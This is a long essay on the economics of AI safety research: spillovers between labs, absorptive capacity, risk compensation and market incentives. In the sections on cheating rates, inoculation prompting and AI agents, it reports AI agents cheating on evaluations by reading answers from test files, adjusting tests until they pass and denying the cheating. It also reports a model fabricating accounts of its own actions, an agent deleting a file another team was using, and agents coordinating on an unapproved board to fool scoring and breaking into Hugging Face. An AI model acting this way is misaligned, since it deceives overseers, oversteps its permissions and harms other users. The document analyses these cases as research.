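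Some evidence also suggests that rivals who do no research of their own discourage a firm's research less than one might expect. Ceccagnoli tested a model of imitation on a 1994 survey of American industrial research. Firms invested more in cutting costs when a larger proportion of their rivals did not innovate, and the presence of such rivals reduced how much copying by other innovators discouraged that investment. This may not apply to safety research, because cutting costs wins customers and preventing rare disasters usually doesn't.

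### Several lines of research at once

More labs can also mean more attempts at a breakthrough. Suppose each lab has an independent 20 percent chance of a breakthrough each year. On average, a single lab would take five years to make one, while the first success among five labs would come after about a year and a half. Each additional lab helps less than the one before. A second lab raises the chance of success in the first year by 16 percentage points, and a tenth raises it by less than 3.

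The other labs benefit only if the winner's method reaches them. Under complete secrecy, four of the five would still be waiting for their own breakthroughs. But openness can also lead labs to pursue the same approach, because building on the leading lab's paper usually takes fewer resources than starting something new. If all five follow one approach, they all fail if it is a dead end, so their combined chance of success is no better than one lab's.

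### How three methods spread

A developer's technical report is good evidence that the developer used a method. A citation is much weaker evidence. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), a paper on generating training data, cites Anthropic's 2022 papers on learning from human feedback and on Constitutional AI. The citations show that the researchers knew of the methods, but not whether any company used them to train a product.

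*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described learning from human feedback and used it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI and Anthropic published versions for language-model assistants in March and April 2022. *Gemini*, Google's December 2023 report on its first Gemini models, describes training them with human feedback and cites Anthropic's paper for the method. However, DeepMind had helped invent the method, so Google was not simply adopting another company's idea.

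The Chinese developers are clearer cases. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists learning from human feedback as a stage of training. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from a start-up founded only the year before, describes specialised staff ranking several answers to the same prompt and rewriting the best one if it wasn't good enough.

The idea was freely available, but Google had to do more work to use it. Google listed about 20 kinds of harm and collected requests that might provoke each one. It then found that text-only safety examples did not help with dangerous requests that combined text and pictures, so it had to create new examples.

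Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, spread faster. A model first criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. An AI then ranks pairs of answers by those principles, which people do in ordinary learning from human feedback. Part of the appeal, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that people mostly have to choose the principles instead of making tens of thousands of individual judgments. Models trained this way also did better on some reasoning tasks.

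Google adopted part of the method within a year. The Gemini report describes a procedure "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI", in which a model used versions of Google's content policy to revise answers and choose between them. According to *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024), Anthropic's constitution had itself drawn on the rules that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow.

DeepSeek, another company founded in 2023, described using "the constitutional AI approach" in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). The model's own votes on answers served as feedback, and the report claims "notable alignment effects". But DeepSeek applied the method to general tasks whose answers a program can't easily check, and the improvement it reported was in subjective evaluations. Better answers to ordinary questions are not necessarily safer, so the report documents DeepSeek's use of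 the method but is weak evidence that the method made its model safer.

Testing tools have a shorter history. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025. Petri uses an AI agent to probe another model in invented situations. Anthropic said the institute had used an early version of Petri to test a Claude model. Rival labs' use of Petri is harder to measure because they can run it privately, and download counts would not show whether the results ever changed a decision to release a model.

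These histories support the claim that new labs become new users of safety methods. Two companies founded after Anthropic published its 2022 papers soon trained models with the same kind of methods. But learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI are famous successes, and both make a chatbot better or cheaper to train. A method that nobody adopted would leave little evidence to study.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, suggests that developers should find it easiest to share advances that give them little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. That may be true of the lab sharing a method, but the lab receiving it has less reason to use chips and engineers' time on a method that gives it no edge. The quick spread of Constitutional AI is therefore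 a poor guide to how widely labs would adopt a test for deception that needs a lot of computing power and staff time.

### Risk compensation

Even if every lab adopts a safety method, AI may not become safer, because labs can use the extra margin of safety to build more dangerous systems. This is called risk compensation. People take more risk because a protective measure has made each step safer, as when a driver brakes later because the car has better brakes.

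Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) built an interactive model of the problem, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before. They are safer at any given level of performance, but companies have raised performance to beat their rivals.

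A made-up case shows how much of the benefit can disappear. Suppose a lab's chance of causing a disaster is 1 percent for each point of its model's performance. At 10 points the chance is 10 percent. A shared method halves the danger per point, so the chance falls to 5 percent. If competition then pushes the lab to 14 points, the chance is 7 percent, and at 20 points it is back to 10. More generally, a method that removes a fraction *c* of the danger per point lowers the risk only if performance rises by a factor of less than

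1/(1 − *c*)

A method that removes half the danger fails if performance doubles, while one that removes nine tenths would still help unless performance rose tenfold.

Labs can't always go faster, though. In the model by Trager and colleagues, a company may already find further performance gains prohibitively expensive. It then can't trade safety for speed, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can. Somewhat careful companies could still go faster, and a small safety improvement may lead them to do so. Modeling Cooperation considered it possible but highly unlikely that a safety improvement would leave the total risk higher than before. In most cases, risk compensation removes part of the benefit or, at worst, all of it.

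Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a similar conclusion about rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Making a technology safer can raise the risk at first, because a state may then deploy a version it had considered too dangerous. Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the risk. Bitter enemies reach that level sooner because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

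The kind of help a method gives matters as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing power gets cheaper, which resembles a shared method that saves labs computing power they can use for anything. In their model, the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X* is the computing power the lab uses for safety, *p* is its system's performance, and *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. The number *θ* measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. When safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power a lab gives them, cheaper computing makes two identical labs safer only if *θ* is below 1. If *θ* is 1.5 and a lab simply doubles its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16 percent.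 If *θ* is 0.5, they rise by about 19 percent. A method that keeps safety from getting harder as models improve should therefore do more good than one that merely frees up chips.

Sharing test results can also intensify the race. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a developer may learn from a rival's results that it is falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests relying more on alignment tests in reports between developers, since tests of dangerous capabilities reveal more about who is ahead. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this worry some support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe kind. They chose the unsafe kind more often when they were behind, and after their opponent had chosen it. These findings were exploratory,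 and participants risked only their own payoffs, whereas a lab that develops AI unsafely could harm everybody.

More competitors may make risk compensation worse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

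Surprisingly, the same model supports sharing capability research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the three labs would slow down to the pace that was best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish, so openness would slow the race much less.

### Does safety research help reckless labs?

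A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, objects that the wrong labs adopt safety research. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The post's argument has four premises:

- Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Cautious labs develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
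- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without a strong push for regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose.

On one view, new safety research slows down the labs that take it seriously. Investors prefer the faster labs, whose stronger models help them improve faster still, until a reckless lab leads the field. When regulation is weak, strong safety research is therefore worse than weak research, which leaves cautious labs close enough to compete. The best outcome, on this view, combines strong research with rules that bind every lab. Some governments have begun to write safety frameworks into law.

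The post lists several ways it could be wrong. Even the worst labs might adopt some of the research. Investors and business customers might prefer safer labs, unsafe labs might lose time to their own failures, and safety tests might take so few resources that they slow no one down. Its author doubted that these would be enough, partly because a misaligned AI might hide the problem until it was too late. The two short replies mostly agreed with the post and did not test its premises. One suggested that many people choose technical research because it interests them, and the other that technically minded people may underestimate policy work.

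The adoption histories count against the fourth premise, at least for some kinds of research. Constitutional AI replaced a great deal of human labour, so labs with quite different attitudes to safety had reason to want it. The argument is more convincing for research that would add another month of testing. Even then, safety research could give a reckless lab's managers selfish reasons to act, for example if it showed convincingly that ordinary training produces models that plot against their owners.

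The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, and more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, then safety measures may only postpone the failure until it is worse. This would apply even if every lab adopted every method. But the argument depends heavily on failure being inevitable, which is close to assuming that alignment research can't succeed. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, also warns that safety work could hasten the use of systems that only seem safe. It adds that the danger is smaller if failures range from minor to severe without a sudden jump, because developers could then learn from the minor ones. In that case, more safety research would be better.

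### When wider uptake outweighs lower spending

For labs that already exist, sharing helps if each gains more research from others than it cuts from its own. Only research that labs put into practice counts. If half of all research leaks but labs apply only half of what they receive, *b* is 0.25, and each of five labs can use twice as much research as it funds. They would be worse off than without sharing if each cut its spending by more than half. Sharing also helps only if labs don't use the whole gain to speed up development.

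Adding labs is harder to justify, because each new lab may cause a disaster. If the number of labs doubles from five to ten, each lab's risk has to fall by about half to keep the total risk the same. Suppose that doubling the research a lab can use halves its risk, that half of all research leaks to other labs, and that no lab cuts spending. The research each lab can use then rises from 3 to 5.5 times what it produces itself, and its risk falls by 45 percent. With twice as many labs, the total risk is still about 9 percent higher.

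More effective research would reverse this result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. If the work of different labs added up in that way, the five newcomers' leaked research would cut the total risk by about 85 percent. The real figure could lie between these cases or outside them, because nobody has measured how quickly alignment research reduces risk.

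Both calculations assume that labs keep spending as much when others join, but in the voluntary contribution model they spend less. If half of all research leaks, each lab's spending falls from 3.6 to 2.0 when five labs become ten, and the research each can use rises only from 10.7 to 10.9. Five more labs could then cause a disaster, and each lab would have almost no extra research to help prevent one. An entrant with weak models would add less danger, and one that tried a new line of research might add more knowledge than its budget suggests. Otherwise, more labs make AI safer only if they have reasons to do alignment research even when a rival is already doing it.

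## Can a lab use others' safety research without doing its own?

The voluntary contribution model assumes that a lab with no alignment researchers can use everything its rivals publish. If a lab needs its own researchers to use other people's results, it gains less from free-riding, and its rivals' publications may even give it a reason to hire alignment researchers.

Economists had usually thought of research as a way to produce new information. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that it also builds a firm's ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They called this ability absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they described it as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, understand it and put it to commercial use.

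### Why reading the papers isn't enough

People learn more easily when they already know something related. In an experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming. Paying one specialist to follow the field isn't enough for a firm, because the colleagues who must use the information need some background too.

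Hiring experts or buying another company helps less than one might expect, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own products and routines, and people acquire it only by working there. For example, an alignment researcher who joins a lab from Anthropic has seen models deceive their testers, but still has to learn how the new lab trains its models and whom to persuade to change the process.

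In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it, however valuable the field becomes. The firm no longer notices signs of that value, and rebuilding the expertise gets more expensive as the field advances. An AI lab could get stuck like this if its managers thought deceptive models were a remote problem. With nobody looking for deception, they would see little evidence that they were wrong.

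### How spillovers can raise spending

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's knowledge is

*z* = *r* + *c*(*r*) × (*bR* + *T*)

where *r* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research, *b* is the share of that research that leaks, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry. The fraction *c* is how much of the outside knowledge the firm can use, and it rises with *r*. If anyone could use outside knowledge without effort, *c* would always be 1.

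When outside knowledge is harder to use, a firm that does a given amount of research can use less of it, but each additional unit of research improves the firm's ability to use it (*c*) by more. Rivals also find it harder to use the knowledge that leaks from the firm, so the firm keeps more of the benefit of its own research.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the usual effect of spillovers. A lab can have no alignment team, a small one for $10 million, or a large one for $25 million. The small team's own results are worth $8 million to the lab and the large team's are worth $14 million, so neither team covers its cost through its own results. But the small team also lets the lab use half of all published research, and the large team lets it use 80 percent. With no team, the lab can use none. The table gives the lab's net return in millions of dollars.

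| Value of published research if the lab could use all of it | No team | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −2 | −11 |
| 20 | 0 | **8** | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 28 | **37** |

This lab wants a larger team when other labs publish more. If it could use all their published research without a team, it would never hire one, because it would always be at least $2 million better off without one.

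The table treats each additional piece of research as equally valuable. In the voluntary contribution model, extra research is worth less the more a lab already has, which pushes the other way. Suppose that a lab can use others' research only in proportion to its own. If others publish *P*, the lab then has the use of *r*(1 + *kP*), where *k* is a constant, and it chooses *r* to maximise

(1 − *a*)·ln(*w* − *r*) + *a*·ln(*r*) + *a*·ln(1 + *kP*)

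The last term doesn't depend on *r*, so the lab spends *aw*, just as it would if it had no rivals. With *a* = 0.1 and budgets of 100, each of five labs spends 10 instead of 2.2. This is still less than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores what its research is worth to the others. Aghion and Jaravel make the same point about the original theory in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*: spillovers may raise research spending but still leave it below the level that is best for society.

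Competition also limits the effect. Cohen and Levinthal expected spillovers to encourage research mainly where a rival's progress does little damage to a firm's profits. Frontier labs compete for many of the same customers, so the effect should be weaker for methods that increase a product's usefulness than for methods that only help prevent catastrophes.

### Evidence from manufacturing

To test the theory, Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers in American manufacturing with government data on research spending from 1975 to 1977. Their sample had 1,719 business units in 318 firms. The managers had used a seven-point scale to rate how relevant each of 11 scientific fields was to progress in their industry.

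Basic science is rarely aimed at a particular firm's problems, so it should be harder to apply than applied science. If the theory is right, relevant basic science should therefore lead firms to do more research of their own. For each basic field, a one-point higher relevance rating was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales. For each applied field, spending was lower by 0.08 percent of sales. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, with an effect like that of some basic ones. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that it was advancing so fast that firms needed more research just to keep up, which would apply even more strongly to AI today.

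The survey also asked how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected new products and processes. Leaks discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where protection was weaker, although this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods used to test it. Leaks discouraged research more in industries dominated by a few firms, as frontier AI is.

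These are correlations based partly on managers' opinions, and the study did not directly measure how hard outside knowledge was to use. Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen studied productivity in a set of industries across thirteen developed countries since 1970. Industries that lagged behind tended to catch up. Research and an educated workforce both played a statistically and economically important part in this, and also contributed directly to innovation. Trade mattered less. According to Aghion and Jaravel, the results imply that economists greatly underestimate the value of research to society if they ignore its role in learning.

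Laggards don't always catch up. They have more to copy but may lack the skilled people to copy it. Aghion and Jaravel point out that when a laggard's absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may give it no additional reason to build that capacity. In that case, publishing more safety research would do little for the labs that most need it.

### What it takes to apply a published method

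Some safety methods are easy to describe and much harder to apply. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a method called inoculation prompting. Models trained on tasks with flawed scoring can learn to cheat, and may then behave badly in other situations too. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the flaws is acceptable in this setting. The model may still cheat there, but is less likely to become untrustworthy elsewhere. The instruction can be a sentence long. To use it well on a new model, a lab needs:

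- Staff who know what failure looks like. Someone has to distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that misbehaves less visibly.
- Computing power for training runs with and without the method. One run can't show whether the method made the difference.
- Access to the training process. A company that buys a finished model over the internet can't change how the developer trained it. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further but can't repeat the earlier stages.
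- Suitable data, which here means training tasks in which cheating is possible. Examples written for another model may not provoke the new one's particular faults.
- Tests of behaviour outside training, since the aim is to stop bad habits from spreading. The tests also have to catch side effects, such as a model that becomes more willing to cheat for ordinary users.

Even a method that needs no training can affect models differently. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of telling 22 frontier models not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without the instruction, cheating accounted for 37 percent of the models' apparent successes. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. The strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the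 overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. A lab could copy the instruction in a minute, but it would have to check its own model's behaviour to know whether the instruction had made things worse.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most up-to-date comparison of how often different labs' AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched at the start of December as a public record of its safety tests. The comparison covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file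 that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
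| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, according to Faisal. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

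A low score doesn't rule out cheating in other situations. In July, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring of a cybersecurity test. This was part of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Skill, effort or unpublished know-how?

All these developers can read the same papers, so the differences must come from something else. Some may lack staff with the skill to apply the research, some may not try hard enough, or OpenAI and Anthropic may know something they haven't published.

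Google's results suggest that lack of skill is not the whole explanation. Its best and worst models in the table are nearly 55 percentage points apart, and its best is only about 7 points behind OpenAI's. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation, so Google could have acquired the skill after building it. But Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated only six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Google's newest models were also among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The company clearly has capable safety staff, though expertise in one kind of safety may not carry over to another.

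Differences in effort fit Google's results better. A company may spend months removing flawed tasks from the training of one model and much less time on a cheaper or more urgent one. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that developers' choices matter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and researchers thought the cause was how developers train and align their models. However, no lab publishes what it spends on preventing cheating in each model, so effort can only be inferred from the results.

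Unpublished know-how could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, which is equally consistent with a recent unpublished discovery and with greater effort. The two explanations overlap, because a company that works harder on a problem learns things that it never writes down.

Effort probably explains most of the variation within companies, and know-how probably explains some of the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over the rest. A better test would be for one of the leaders to publish a detailed account of how it reduced cheating. If cheating rates at other labs then fell quickly, those labs had lacked the knowledge. If rates hardly changed, they more likely lacked effort or the ability to use what they read.

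### Reproductions and AI agents

Researchers outside the labs have reproduced some methods that the labs had described only in outline. In November 2025, Sharan Maiya and three colleagues released code and data for character training, which labs use to give an assistant a consistent personality and set of values. They applied it to three open-weight models, giving everyone else a working version to start from. One of the four researchers, Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic, so the project doesn't show that outsiders could have reproduced the method from the labs' public descriptions alone.

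AI agents may make such copying much easier. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced PaperBench, which tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The best agent scored 21 percent on average. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored about 41 percent after two days' work. Developers have since released far more capable agents, so these scores are a poor guide to how hard copying is now. The papers also covered machine learning in general, and reproducing an experiment is easier than making its method work on a different model.

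Agents can take over more of the programming than of the judgement. They may also cheat when checking whether a safety method works, for instance by adjusting the test until the model passes. CyberScoop reported that in AISI's tests, models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. A lab without experienced safety staff might accept a faked result and release the model.

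If agents become reliable at this work, labs will have less need to do their own research to learn from that of others. In the made-up case with $60 million worth of published research, suppose agents let the lab use 80 percent of it with no team, 85 percent with a small team and 90 percent with a large one. The net returns are then $48 million, $49 million and $43 million, so the lab now does best with a small team instead of a large one. It uses slightly more of other labs' research than before, but produces less that they can use.

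## What does a lab gain for itself from safety research?

A lab that can copy most of its rivals' safety methods may still do its own research if the work brings in money. Safety research can win customers who want reliable products, help a lab hire and keep staff, reassure regulators and investors, and prevent accidents that would hurt the lab itself.

Adding these private gains to the voluntary contribution model raises the amount of research each lab does. If each dollar of research returns *h* dollars in extra profit, its net cost to the lab is 1 − *h* dollars, and the lab does 1/(1 − *h*) times as much research as it would without that return. In the earlier case of five labs with budgets of 100, each spends 2.2 on research when *h* is zero, 4.3 when *h* is 0.5 and 10.9 when *h* is 0.8. Once *h* reaches 1, the research pays for itself and a lab will do it whatever its rivals do.

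The return varies a great deal between kinds of research, mainly because people can reward only the safety they can see.

### What customers can see

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that the model flattered them. Anyone could spot that fault in an ordinary conversation. That spring, many people kept using o3, another OpenAI model, because it was more capable than the alternatives, even though researchers had caught it making up accounts of its own actions.

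George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens when buyers can't see quality at all. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon") but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and buyers offer even less. In Akerlof's numerical example, every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth only *p*/2 to their owners on average, and therefore 3*p*/4 to buyers. Nobody will pay *p*, so no cars are sold.

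AI labs can also choose how good a product to make. Say a careful lab's assistant costs $70 per customer to supply and is worth $100 to the customer, while a careless lab's costs $50 and is worth $60. If customers can tell them apart, the careful lab earns $30 per customer and the careless one $10. If they can't, and half the products are careful, both sell for $80. The careful lab now earns $10 and the careless one $30, so careful labs have a reason to become careless. If they all do, the price falls to $60 and every lab earns $10, a third of what each would earn if all were careful.

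Everyday reliability partly avoids this problem. A software company can count how often an AI agent breaks its code and switch to another supplier, and public comparisons such as Gray Swan's cheating rates help buyers who can't run their own tests. Deception is much harder to judge, because a model that hides its aims well looks like an honest one in daily use, and very few people could check a lab's technical argument that its model is honest. Most buyers would have to rely on a regulator or a testing institute, and even then they would have little reason to pay one supplier extra for lowering a risk that everybody shares.

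### Credible signals and publicity

A careful lab can try to prove that it is careful. Michael Spence showed in 1973 when this works, using the example of workers who get an education to prove their ability to employers. The signal has to be worth sending for the good type and too expensive for the bad type to imitate. If *B* is what a lab gains when people believe it is careful, the condition is

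cost to a careful lab < *B* < cost to a careless lab

Suppose *B* is $50 million. A demanding outside audit might cost a careful lab $20 million and a careless one $80 million, because the careless lab would have to fix more faults before it could pass. Only the careful lab then submits to the audit. If a laxer audit would cost the careless lab only $30 million to pass, both labs get the certificate and buyers can't use it to tell them apart.

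An expensive gesture is good evidence that a lab is careful only if it would cost a careless lab more. A month's delay to a launch costs careful and careless labs about the same in lost sales, so on its own it mostly shows that the lab can afford to wait. A guarantee to compensate customers for damage is better evidence. If one lab's agents cause damage in one job out of a thousand and another's in one out of a hundred, the same guarantee costs the second lab ten times as much. But customers can claim only for damage they notice and can prove.

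A lab gives up almost nothing by making a safety promise until it has to keep it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's commitment to pause training if it could not keep the risks low enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a lab will never have to keep a pledge to slow down only if every other lab verifiably does so. Its author admitted having no proof that the company's warnings were marketing.

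Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she described Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The change shows that customers and investors should discount safety promises by any lab, whether or not the original promise was sincere, since a sincere company could also give way to competition.

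Published research has a similar weakness as a signal. A good paper on detecting deception shows that a lab employs skilled people, but not that managers use the method before a launch. Even a careless lab can fund a small team to write papers. A lab sends a more convincing signal when it lets outside evaluators test unreleased models and publish unfavourable conclusions, because doing so is riskier for labs with more to hide.

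### Client firms that pay for safety

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one AI provider serves several competing client firms, and only the clients lose directly from an error. The analysis covers ordinary errors like the chatbot's, not catastrophes.

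The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients choose how much to produce and compete for consumers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

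where *n* is the number of training examples the provider uses and *k* is the number the client adds. The cost with perfect training is *a*, while *b* measures how expensive errors are and *β* how quickly training removes them. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit a client's task less well than its own do. But the provider's examples help every client, and a client's examples help only that client.

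Competition pushes the clients to invest more than is best for the industry's profit. A client with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although moving them from one firm to another does nothing for the industry. A small cut in a client's costs is therefore worth more to that client than to the industry, by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*)

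where *m* is the number of clients and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five clients and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, the clients aim for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

That doesn't make their products too safe. Tsoy also uses a broader standard that adds consumers' benefit from the products, and by that standard these five clients still invest too little. With *γ* = 0.5, they would invest too much by the broader standard only if there were at least eight of them. Neither standard counts the harm that errors do to consumers.

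In the same example, going from five clients to ten lowers the level of training each client aims for by about 19 percent, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. If frontier labs compete in a similar way, a new lab would make visible safety matter more in competition between labs, but each lab would have less business at stake.

The provider can't collect the full value of its work, because it profits from safety only through fees and bargains over them after it has paid for the training. Suppose it gets half of what the model is worth to each client, charges a flat subscription, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the clients also do some training, the provider then uses about a quarter as many training examples as would be best for the industry. Because each client bargains alone, the provider never receives the extra payment that the clients would gladly make together for more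 training.

The finished products are no less safe in that case, because the clients make up the difference. But the clients waste money, since each does work that the provider could have done once for all of them. With enough clients, the provider may do so much safety work that the clients add none. The provider can then even do more than is best for the industry's profit, if the clients compete fiercely and it bargains well.

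A legal minimum standard never lowers safety in Tsoy's model, whether it applies to the provider or to the clients. A very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead clients to give up AI. Subsidising the provider would more directly address the gap between what it earns from safety work and what that work is worth. These results assume that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

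The main analysis assumes a single provider, so clients cannot leave for a safer competitor. It also models safety as more training with known methods. It gives good reason to expect labs to apply these methods for paying clients, but little reason to expect them to pay to discover new ones.

### Staff who care how the lab behaves

A lab's employees can see much of what its customers can't. If employees prefer a careful employer, being careful may help the lab hire better people or spend less on pay.

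Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received after their postdoctoral training. It compared offers to the same person because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay. Publishing can also make scientists more productive by keeping them in touch with research elsewhere, which should raise their pay, but in this small sample their willingness to accept less pay for the freedom to do science had the stronger effect.

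If AI researchers will accept lower pay in return for being allowed to publish, a lab that lets them publish alignment research recovers part of its cost. Some of them clearly place a high value on being able to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' shares.

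The figures on retention are less clear. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. But Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares were rising, which would attract people with no interest in safety. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits, though safety was far less central to its public image.

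A reputation for safety can also attract people who resign and criticize the lab publicly when it disappoints them. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and resigned on September 8, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

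Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February, warning in a letter of a world in peril.

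These are a few prominent cases, and nobody knows how many other employees left quietly, or how many stayed because they thought the company was careful. The cases suggest that a reputation for safety is hard to fake, since a careless lab that faked one would hire the people most likely to expose it. This check is weaker if staff fear for their jobs, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed said their colleagues might have this fear.

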